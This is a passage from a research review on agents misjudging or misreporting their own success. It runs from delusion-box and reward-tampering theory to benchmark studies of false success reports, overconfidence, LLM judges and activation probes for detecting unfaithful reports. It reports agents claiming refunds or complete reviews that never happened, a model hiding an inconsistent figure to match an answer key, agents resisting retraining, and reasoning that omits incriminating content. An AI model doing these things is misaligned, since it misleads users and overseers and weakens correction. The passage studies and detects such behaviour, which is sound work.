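An agent that uses the delusion box need not have any false beliefs. The goal-seeking agent can know that the parcel is still in the mailroom. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and the fake observation meets that condition. The argument therefore applies to agents whose designers defined success by what the agent observes. It does not show that an agent whose goal concerns the parcel itself would also fake the observation.

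An agent that uses the box may still act in the world. Ring and Orseau consider a version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself full reward as long as its code stays intact.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed in 2012 that an agent should compute utility from its model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. The agent would choose an action as follows:

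1. It learns a model from its history h of actions and observations. In a definition that Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, sets out, the model is the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length. This favours short programs that explain the history well.
2. For each possible action, it uses the model to predict what will happen in the world.
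3. Its utility function finds the relevant object in the predicted world, such as the parcel, and assigns a value to its condition.

Suppose the robot considers taping a photograph of the parcel in front of its camera. Its model predicts that the camera will show a parcel but the real parcel will stay in the mailroom, so the photograph adds no utility. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this reasoning with his own reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

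Hibbard's case rested on examples of agents that do not choose self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter give a short general proof under one condition. They split the state of the world into an inner state x, which includes the parcel, and a part d that describes what the agent has done to its sensors. Let B be the agent's present probabilities. If its utility u depends only on x, the value of an action a is:

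V(a) = Σ B(x, d | a)·u(x) = Σ B(x | a)·u(x)

The first sum runs over all combinations of x and d, and the second only over x. Since d drops out, the agent gains nothing merely by changing its sensors.

The condition is necessary because sensors are part of the world too. A utility function that assigns maximum utility to any world in which the reward sensor reads 1 is also a function of the state of the world, and an agent with that function would tamper with the sensor. Computing utility from a model is therefore not enough. The utility function also has to identify the parcel in that model, and Everitt and Hutter point out that designers may find this very hard if the agent represents the world in a neural network they cannot interpret.

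### Deliver the parcel or overwrite the record

Suppose a delivery is worth 100 to the robot and making the trip subtracts 5. The robot delivers the parcel successfully nine times in ten, and after each attempt it looks with a perfect camera and records what it sees. It could instead write "delivered" in its record and erase every trace of having done so, which would subtract only 1. It would later be certain that the parcel was in room 4, although the parcel had never left the mailroom.

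The robot can score these options by how strongly it will later believe φ, or by how probable it now thinks φ will be.

| | Deliver | Overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Average later belief that the parcel is in room 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Present belief that the parcel will be in room 4 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Score by later belief** | 90 − 5 = 85 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| **Score by present belief** | 90 − 5 = 85 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

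A robot that scores its options by what it will later believe overwrites the record. It would do so even if carrying never failed, because delivering would then score 95 and overwriting scores 99. A robot that scores them by its present belief about the parcel delivers it.

Both robots could use the same goal test and stop as soon as "delivered" appears in their records. They differ in how they choose their actions before then. An agent that tests its goal by its beliefs may therefore still be aiming at a state of the world rather than at a belief, and the test alone does not show which.

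Delivering scores the same on both measures because looking with a correctly modelled sensor leaves the robot's average belief unchanged. The two scores differ only if an action breaks the link between evidence and belief, as erasing the traces does. If the robot remembered what it had written and reasoned correctly, it would later believe that the parcel was in the mailroom, and overwriting would score −1 on both measures.

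### Rewards computed from beliefs

An agent can be rewarded based on its beliefs without gaining from false ones, if those beliefs account for its own tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work out when this holds in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their examples of tampering include an imagined self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

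Their proposed remedy, taken from Hibbard, is to feed the agent's belief state into the reward function. This does not reward a plan to overwrite the record, because the agent compares plans by predicting what its *current* model would conclude from the whole sequence of actions and observations, including any tampering. A robot that plans to tape a photograph to its lens predicts that it would believe there is a photograph on the lens and the parcel is in the mailroom.

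The agent might still have a reason to interfere with its model, because models can represent the same belief in different ways. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the parcel has arrived as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that always uses the first number would then reward the agent for believing that the parcel is missing. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its present model, which could mean resisting further training. The paper's alternative is an agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. Such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

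Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly and the belief state tracks progress on the task. The paper illustrates the need for tracking with a small grid world where an agent collects diamonds. The agent can stick up to four pictures of diamonds or rocks over parts of its view, but all of them come off if it tries to add a fifth. Because the view can clear again, a model trained to predict observations predicts better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are.

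The delivery robot may lack such a reason. If it learns about room 4 only from a status page, and nothing it observes depends on where the parcel actually is, a model trained to predict its observations needs to represent only the page. The robot's belief state might then contain nothing about the parcel that the reward function could use.

### When the agent is also unsure what its goal is

Designers may not want to write down a utility function. In Everitt and Hutter's scheme, the agent instead infers one from rewards. It can then also manipulate its belief about what its goal is, by looking for evidence that the goal is something easy to achieve.

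In their example, a chess-playing agent is two-thirds sure that its principal wants it to win and one-third sure that the principal wants it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or a losing one, worth −1 if the principal wants a win and +1 if the principal wants a loss. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should take the neutral position. But suppose it loses and fixes its reward sensor at +1. Only a principal who wanted a loss would give +1 for a lost game, so the agent would become certain that its principal wanted it to lose. An agent without safeguards gives this plan a value of 1 and chooses it.

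Everitt and Hutter prevent this by requiring that, in every state an action might lead to, each reward has the probability implied by the agent's present beliefs about its goal. In the lost position, those beliefs give a reward of +1 a probability of one-third, but the rigged sensor makes it certain, so the agent may not take this action. They compare the rule to looking in a fridge, where seeing milk should change one's belief about whether there is milk, but deciding to look should not.

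They proved that an agent under this constraint values actions by its present beliefs about the goal, and so has no incentive to shift those beliefs. They also tested the constraint in a toy model with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which a delusion gave it the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only undeluded states. Both the theorem and the test cover a single action followed by a single reward, and extending them to longer sequences was an open problem.

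An agent may also try to change what other people want. If the robot's reward is the recipient's rating, the robot could earn it by persuading the recipient to be content without the parcel. Hibbard's 2015 paper proposes comparing how people would have valued a course of events before an action with how they value the same events afterwards. Suppose the recipient would have rated a missing parcel at 0.1 before the conversation and rates it at 0.8 afterwards. The rise of 0.7 comes from changing the recipient, so under the strictest version of the rule the conversation earns the robot nothing.

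### Mistakes that nobody intended

These designs remove a motive for self-delusion, but they don't make the agent's beliefs true. Hibbard acknowledges that his proposal requires an accurate model. For example, if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This could happen even though he has no wish to deceive himself and his goal concerns his hair rather than his beliefs about it.

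The delivery robot can make a similar mistake. Suppose it believes that a button on its control panel calls a courier who delivers successfully 95% of the time. In fact, the button only writes "delivered" in the record. Pressing it carries a penalty of 1.

| | What the robot calculates | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel itself | 85 | 85 on average |
| Press the button | 95 − 1 = 94 | −1 every time |

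Pressing the button scores 94 whether the robot judges the result by its later belief or its present belief, because it expects its record to match what the courier does. So it presses the button, and the parcel stays in the mailroom. The outcome is the same as if the robot had overwritten the record on purpose. The error bound for agents with correct models does not apply, because this robot's model is wrong.

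Comparing more options can make such mistakes more likely. If the robot considers a hundred ways of getting the parcel delivered, values 99 of them correctly at 85 or less, and overrates one at 94, it will choose the overrated one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe the same danger for agents that learn from rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. An agent may come to prefer states in which a sensory error gives it the maximum reward although the true reward is small, even if it neither caused the error nor knows about it. The paper reports that traditional reinforcement-learning methods do badly in such environments even under strong simplifying assumptions.

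Everitt and Hutter rule out accidental delusion by assuming that an agent's sensors stay intact unless it deliberately interferes with them. They argue that this is realistic because interference usually takes effort. The argument seems reasonable for deliberate tampering with a reward sensor, but it would not cover a tray sensor that sticks or a colleague who edits the mailroom's database.

### From ideal agents to trained systems

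The formal results concern agents that maximize a stated quantity, and a trained system may not be such an agent. Suppose engineers reward a robot during training whenever its record reads "delivered", and nobody gives it a way to edit the record. The trained robot might aim to get parcels into room 4, aim to make the record read "delivered", or simply repeat movements that earned rewards. Its behavior in training could be identical in all three cases. The delusion-box argument predicts what the robot would do with an editable record if it maximizes what is recorded, but training alone does not establish that the robot has this goal.

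The guarantees against tampering have the same limit. The 2019 paper on reward tampering considers only incentives that come from maximizing reward, not from other objectives an agent might have. It also assumes that the reward function and the predictive model are private to the agent, so that they influence the world only through the agent's actions. A delivery record is often not private. If mailroom staff read "delivered" and stop looking for the parcel, the record has affected the world directly, and the proof no longer applies.

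Hibbard expected practical systems to rely on statistical learning, and suggested that safety claims about them might need statistical confidence levels instead of logical proofs. He found it hard to imagine proving that a learned model would always prevent an agent from altering human values, but thought one might estimate the probability that it would.

An experiment could give a trained robot the choice in the overwrite example. If it writes "delivered" without moving the parcel, it may value the record, or it may have mistaken the write command for a way to call a courier. Experimenters could separate these explanations by first showing the robot that the command does not move the parcel. A robot that understood the demonstration and wanted the parcel in room 4 would stop using the command, while one that wanted the record would continue. The robot's reports alone could not distinguish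 the two explanations, because a system can report a success it does not believe in.

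## Experiments that compare believed with actual success

To measure how often agents are wrong about their own success, researchers usually have the agent report whether it succeeded once it stops, then compare the report with the actual outcome. Users act on this report, though it doesn't always show what the agent believes.

### A household robot's verdicts

In *From Language to Action*, a language model controls a simulated robot with a wheeled base and one arm. The model calls tools to move the robot, grab an object or put it down, and each tool returns text. The program keeps no separate list of facts about the world, so the model must track the objects through its conversation record and notes. To stop, it calls a tool named End-Task and states whether it believes the task succeeded. The researchers then read the objects' true positions from the simulator.

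The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a set of three shelves. The second was to swap the mug and the cube. The robot could hold only one object at a time, so it had to put one of them down somewhere else first. The swap began only if the first task had succeeded.

| Model | Shelf runs | Succeeded | Swap runs | Succeeded | Failed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% | 45 |
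| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% | 108 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% | 75 |

All three models that failed at the swap reported success in some failed runs. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run, so about 231 of its 306 swap runs were correct stops and 75 were false achievements. Its reports were therefore useless as evidence that a run had succeeded.

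Misread camera images can't explain these errors, because the robot had no camera. Its tool for looking around returned the names and locations of nearby objects directly from the simulator.

Some runs failed before the robot moved. A model that had just finished the first task sometimes refused the second because it believed the swap was already done. The researchers repeated the request and counted the run as a failure if the model still refused after ten attempts. The GOAL robot that lost its parcel in the corridor could not accept repeated requests either, because it also believed its task was done.

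The model's verdicts also affected later runs, because the robot saved each End-Task report in a searchable memory and labelled it with the model's own verdict instead of the simulator's. A failed swap could therefore be saved as an example of success. Qwen's success rate on the swap fell slightly as memories accumulated. The researchers suspected that wrong labels caused the drop and proposed an external check on them.

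The robot and the objects started in the same places every time, so DeepSeek's 306 swap runs are repeated attempts at one problem. The researchers also ran quantised versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which store each number in the model with less precision and can perform worse. Claude's perfect record covers only 16 swaps, and a model that fails 17% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. Claude never failed, so its runs cannot show how it would have reported a failure.

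### Goals reached without a report

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes of household tasks, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The robot received only camera images, with no message about whether an action had worked. It had to end each episode with a report, which a program checked against the simulator's hidden state.

Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely reported success in 24.6% of episodes, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress, neither moving closer to the target nor changing anything relevant. The model may have misjudged the situation or used the report simply to end the episode.

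This design also shows the opposite error. InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, reached the goal in 399 episodes but ended 201 of them without any report, mostly because it kept moving until it ran out of steps. This looks like missed achievement, although a model could recognize that it had finished and still not report it.

Chen and colleagues then told the robot after each action whether it was too far from an object to use it and whether something had blocked its path. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes it both completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points. Better information about failed actions can therefore prevent false reports without making the agent much more successful, although for Gemini 3.1 Pro the share completed and reported correctly rose by 13 points.

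### False success reports in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents using 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each run was scored on the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent told the customer, and 1,730 runs failed. In a typical false success, the agent tells the customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund.

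Advani sorted the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. The first set covered claims of completion ("successfully", "has been", "you're all set"). The second covered admissions of failure, transfers to a human and questions about whether to proceed ("I cannot", "shall I proceed"). Runs with phrases from only the first set counted as false successes (616), those with phrases from only the second as honest failures (753), and those with both or neither as ambiguous (361).

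To check the labels, a person read 100 runs labeled as false successes and 100 labeled as honest failures, and agreed with 92 and 91 of the labels, respectively. The sample left out the ambiguous runs, so the total number of false successes is less certain than this agreement suggests. False successes make up 36% of all failures, but the share would be 56% if every ambiguous run also ended in a false claim.

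The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in this reasoning the model tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### How many success claims were false

A customer who is told that a refund is on its way does not know whether the run failed, so the relevant figure for them is the share of success claims that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, there were 8,762 claims, of which 616, or 7%, were false. If only four-fifths of the successful runs ended with a claim, the share would be 8.6%.

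| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 7% |

The two shares differ because most runs succeeded. An agent that fails once in a hundred runs and claims success every time is right in 99% of its claims. That percentage can be lower for an agent that usually reports its failures, if it fails often enough.

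Advani's second data set, in which agents failed often, comes from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated email, payment, shopping and other apps. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani did not need to search for phrases. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result, so Advani excluded them. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and 1,425 of these (75.8%) were marked "success".

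These two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, but only 589 of those claims came from runs that had succeeded, so 71% were false. False success was about twice as common as on tau2-bench when measured as a share of failures, and ten times as common when measured as a share of claims, because so few of the claims were true.

### Results with newer models

Two studies from September 2026 tested more recent models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. They compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

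In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. The rate of explicit claims ranged from 9.8% for Grok-4.6 to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. If every complete review also came with a claim of completeness, 409 of 775 such claims, or 53%, were false. That is much higher than the 7% on tau2-bench, but Smyth and colleagues built demanding collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their result shows that newer models can make many false claims, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary work.

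Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The other study, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), found a different error in the newest model it tested. It used the telecom tasks from tau2-bench and had the agent end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task. It then compared each tag with the state of the environment. The table gives the share of correct tags for four OpenAI models, in order of release.

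| Model | While the task was under way | After the task was complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

When the older models mislabeled their progress during a task, they usually tagged an earlier stage than the one they had reached, so they understated their progress. GPT-6 Astra never tagged an unfinished task as complete, but after completing a task, it tagged more than half of its messages with an unfinished stage. In the terms used for the delivery robot, GPT-6 Astra's reports contained missed achievements but no false achievements.

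Astra may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, Wang and colleagues found 42 messages that Astra sent after completion but before any sign of confirmation, and it tagged none of them as complete. The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also depend on removing a formatting wrapper that the researchers' program rejected. With the wrapper left in, Astra scored zero throughout.

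### Language models as judges

A company that uses such agents might have a second language model judge from each conversation whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role. Each model output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which gave every run a score for how likely it was to have failed.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a judge's accuracy. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

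The best result on tau2-bench was 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and the agent's last message removed by Advani. The judges did little better when told to go through the conversation turn by turn or when given the official task description with the expected actions.

Advani argues that confident language misled the judges. In a separate comparison, three judges' failure scores averaged 0.27 to 0.36 higher for honest failures than for false successes. Every run in both groups had failed, so an accurate judge would have scored them alike. But confident language explains only part of the problem, because the best judge still reached only 0.605 when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.

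The judges' AUROC on AppWorld, at most 0.54, is weaker evidence against them than it appears. Advani again asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, but the test set contained only false successes and honest failures. The correct answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score, which yields an AUROC of 0.5.

Judges do better in some settings. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and had a small language model check the runs against the written procedure. When the model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged the faulty runs no more often than the correct runs they were made from. The faults were artificial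 and the procedure had only six steps, which may explain why step-by-step checking helped here and not on tau2-bench. Even with step-by-step checking, the model caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. Of the faults tested, this is the most like a false success report, because the agent acts correctly but tells the customer something false.

Reading the state of the software directly appears to be more reliable than having a language model judge success. *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop applications, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge agreed on 95. But someone has to write the program and know in advance what state counts as success.

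### What a simple text classifier can detect

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers to tell false successes from real ones. They count words and pairs of neighbouring words in the agent's closing message and learn which are typical of each group. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, two of these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

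These classifiers learn how agents in a particular setting write when they are wrong, without checking whether a refund exists, so they do not transfer well to other settings. Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70 on average. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the best one's score recovered to 0.83.

Advani's labeling rule may also have made false successes easier to detect. A failed run counted as a false success only if its last message contained a phrase such as "has been", but successful runs didn't need to contain one. A classifier could therefore gain some accuracy just by recognizing those phrases. The AUROC barely changed when Advani removed the 30 most important words and phrases, and training on everything except the last message worked nearly as well. But in both checks the same tasks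 could appear in training and testing, so the classifier might have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

Advani's comparison for practical use overstates the classifier's advantage. If a human reviews the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds only 13%. But the two figures come from different mixtures of runs, as the reported precision (the share of flagged runs that really were false successes) shows:

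share of false successes in the mixture = share flagged × precision ÷ share found

This gives a false-success share of about 7% for the classifier's runs (0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72) and about 45% for the judge's (0.10 × 0.58 ÷ 0.13). When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. AUROC does not depend on this share, so it is a better basis for comparison, and the classifier leads by 0.83 to 0.64. But half of the runs the classifier flags are false alarms, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should check.

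On AppWorld, a classifier that read the sequence of app commands scored 0.95 at separating false successes from honest failures, but the agent's own status already separates those. The result does not show that the classifier can separate false successes from real ones, which is what a company needs.

### Why false success was rare in telecom

In the telecom tasks, only 15 of 442 failures were false successes. The customer in these tasks can also act and check the result, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records. If the agent claims to have fixed a phone's data connection, the customer can test it and reply that it still doesn't work.

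The figure may be low because independent verification discourages false claims, but Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain in the data with such verification. It may also be low because telecom agents hand over more of their difficult cases. Wang and colleagues report that 20 of the 114 telecom tasks require a transfer to a human, and Advani counts a message about a transfer as an honest failure. By that method, 79% of telecom failures were honest.

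Tau2-bench also has a version of the telecom tasks in which the agent works without a customer and ends the run by calling a function named "done". Wang and colleagues report that runs ending this way scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks for GPT-4.1 and on 30 of 114 for GPT-5.5. In one run, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent measured 27.5 and called "done" anyway. This fits the idea that a customer would have caught the mistake. But Wang and colleagues caution that a score of zero alone does not show that the agent made a false claim, and neither model was among the eight in Advani's data.

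Even if the customer does make the difference, it may be because the customer states the failure plainly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined agents whose tools had failed to return a value. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. An automatic error message might therefore work as well as a customer who checks, at least for failures that the software can detect. Researchers could test this by running the same models on the same telecom tasks in three conditions: with a customer who tests the phone, with an automatic message that gives the test result, and with neither.

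## Whether a false success report shows a false belief

An agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. It may have misread a tool's reply and believe that the refund exists. It may represent the failure correctly and report success anyway. Or it may have no settled view, and write "you're all set" because support conversations usually end like that. Comparing the report with the database doesn't show which explanation is right, but the explanations predict different behaviour from the agent in other situations.

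| | The agent believes the refund exists | It represents the failure and reports success | It has no settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later behaviour | Takes steps that depend on the refund | Avoids steps that would expose the failure, or quietly tries again | Depends on what the next message brings up |
| Follow-up questions | Gives the same answer until it gets new evidence | May keep up the claim with the customer and admit the failure elsewhere | Changes its answer with the wording |
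| Stated confidence | High whoever asks | High to the customer, lower where it has no reason to mislead | Shifts with the way the question is put |
| Internal activations | Whatever encodes completion looks as it does after a real refund | It looks as it does after an honestly reported failure | It resembles neither reliably |

These are tendencies, and one model may do all three on different tasks. In *From Language to Action*, some models refused to start the swap because they took it to be done already. That looks like a false belief, because the models both made the claim and acted on it.

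### What happens when a user challenges the report

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected 395 claims from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In each case, a user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

Many of these false reports look like mistakes the agent hadn't noticed. One agent, repairing a database with missing tables, added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then found that its code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although the changes had not reached the user's pull request. It discovered that it had sent them to the wrong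 repository only after several checks and a failed attempt. An agent that already knew about the error would not have needed to search for it, though it could have faked the search.

Other claims contradicted information the agent already had. One agent reported that the number of pending to-do files had risen from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10. If it believed the figure, it had misread or miscounted its own records.

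The admissions are weak evidence. Yang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent made one, so their collection can't show how often agents do. An agent may also make an admission merely because a user insists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that Opus 5 sometimes agrees with a user on a point it knows is wrong.

### Asking for a probability of success

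An agent's confidence is *calibrated* if it succeeds at 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise at every other level. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. ECE doesn't measure this, so an agent that succeeds at 35% of its tasks and always predicts 35% gets a perfect score of zero without being able to tell the two apart.

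In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This second agent could not run tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
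| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The reviewing agent had no failure of its own to hide, so its high estimates were probably not attempts at concealment. The models seem to find flawed patches convincing, which suggests that an agent could write such a patch and sincerely believe it worked. In one task, the reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of working. It had missed that a later part of the program would leave out the new field. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed this in the code and gave the patch 25%.

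Other results fit better with agents having no settled view about success. When agents based on Claude estimated the chance of success, their average was 58% a quarter of the way through a run, 17% three quarters of the way through, and 61% for finished patches. Some of this variation is reasonable, because half-finished work looks less likely to succeed. But confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed.

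Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12), so it became more cautious without becoming better at spotting failures. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but the difference was not statistically significant.

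The overconfidence also appears outside software tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining confidence estimates from GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks. The model was overconfident in every combination of method and benchmark, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

### What developers find in a model's private reasoning

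Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs that a model knew its report was false. Anthropic ran an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training and found "a surprising number" in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure. In a puzzle about folding a cube, the model settled on option B as a guess in its reasoning, but in its reply it presented B as the result of checking where the diagonals met. The claim to have checked could be customary wording, since answers to puzzles usually come with an explanation.

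Another case is harder to explain as a false belief. Opus 5 calculated a company's working capital as 3,300, which was not among the answer options, and tried to guess which option the answer key contained. It noted that showing one of the figures would reveal the inconsistency, and decided to "omit the detailed current liabilities total". It then reported a result of about 3,600. So a model can, at least sometimes, represent the true result and act to keep it out of its report.

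Anthropic found answers at least this misleading about the underlying computation in fewer than 0.01% of completions monitored during internal use. Most of the monitored completions presumably involved no failure that could be misreported, so this figure can't be compared with the share of failed runs that end in a false success report.

The card also contains evidence of one way Opus 5 could make a false report that it believes. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft, and the review mentioned preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An agent that trusts a subagent's false report is like robot B when it believes robot A's report that the parcel has arrived.

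*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier model's card, objects that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so they may share its blind spots. Both objections apply to the training review of Opus 5, which relied on Opus 4.8 to summarize the episodes.

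The first objection may be growing more serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what the reasoning contains. The absence of an admission of failure in Astra's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it believes its report than it would be for Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, but that category is broader than false reports.

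### MCAIR: predicting false reports from internal activations

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for evidence in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They judge whether the record of each run shows that the agent completed the task as required, and whether the agent's final report claims or strongly implies that it did. A run is *completion-unfaithful* if the report claims a completion that the record does not support. An honest report of failure counts as faithful. They set aside the opposite error, completing a task without claiming to, and avoid the word "deception" because a record of actions does not reveal intent.

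The data set contains 3,210 runs by three fairly small open models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it. Some tasks were impossible by design, for example because the file reader was broken or the document to download did not exist. Runs on these tasks produced 940 false reports of success and 839 honest reports of failure. The other 1,431 runs were successes on separate, solvable tasks. Each task had three versions of the agent's instructions. One urged the agent not to give up, one gave no such encouragement, and one required it to report any limitation.

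At every step, the model reads the task and the history so far, and each layer of the network represents each piece of this text as a list of several thousand numbers. Xu and colleagues take the list for the last piece, just before the model writes its next step. They combine the lists from the first step, the two or three steps before the report, and the report itself. They then train a *probe*, here a logistic regression, to predict from a weighted sum of these numbers whether the report will be false.

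On tasks held out from training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models. The best language-model judge scored between 0.83 and 0.84, even though judges could read the agent's files and the record of its actions. At the chosen threshold, the probe detected 83% to 88% of false reports, and 73% to 78% of the reports it flagged were false.

### What the probe may be detecting

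Some of this accuracy could come from recognizing impossible tasks. Every false report came from an impossible task, while 63% of the faithful runs came from solvable ones. A probe that detected only whether a task was solvable would rank every false report above every success, and would do no better than chance against honest failures. Its AUROC would be:

0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82

The actual probe did better than this, so it must also distinguish false reports from honest failures. If the test runs had the same mixture as the whole data set, its AUROC on that comparison was at least about 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model. Knowing only which of the five kinds of impossible task the agent faced would give an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.72.

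The remaining signal may not be knowledge that the agent failed. The probe became less accurate when Xu and colleagues removed the activations from the first step, which precede any attempt at the task. At that point the model can represent how difficult the task looks or what its instructions demand, but not that a download has failed.

The signal also depends on the kind of task. When the training data included no web-search tasks, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 on them, no better than guessing. Adding a small set of labelled web examples raised this to 0.84. The same model's probe scored 0.90 on PDF tasks without any labelled PDF examples, so some of what it learned carries over to other kinds of task.

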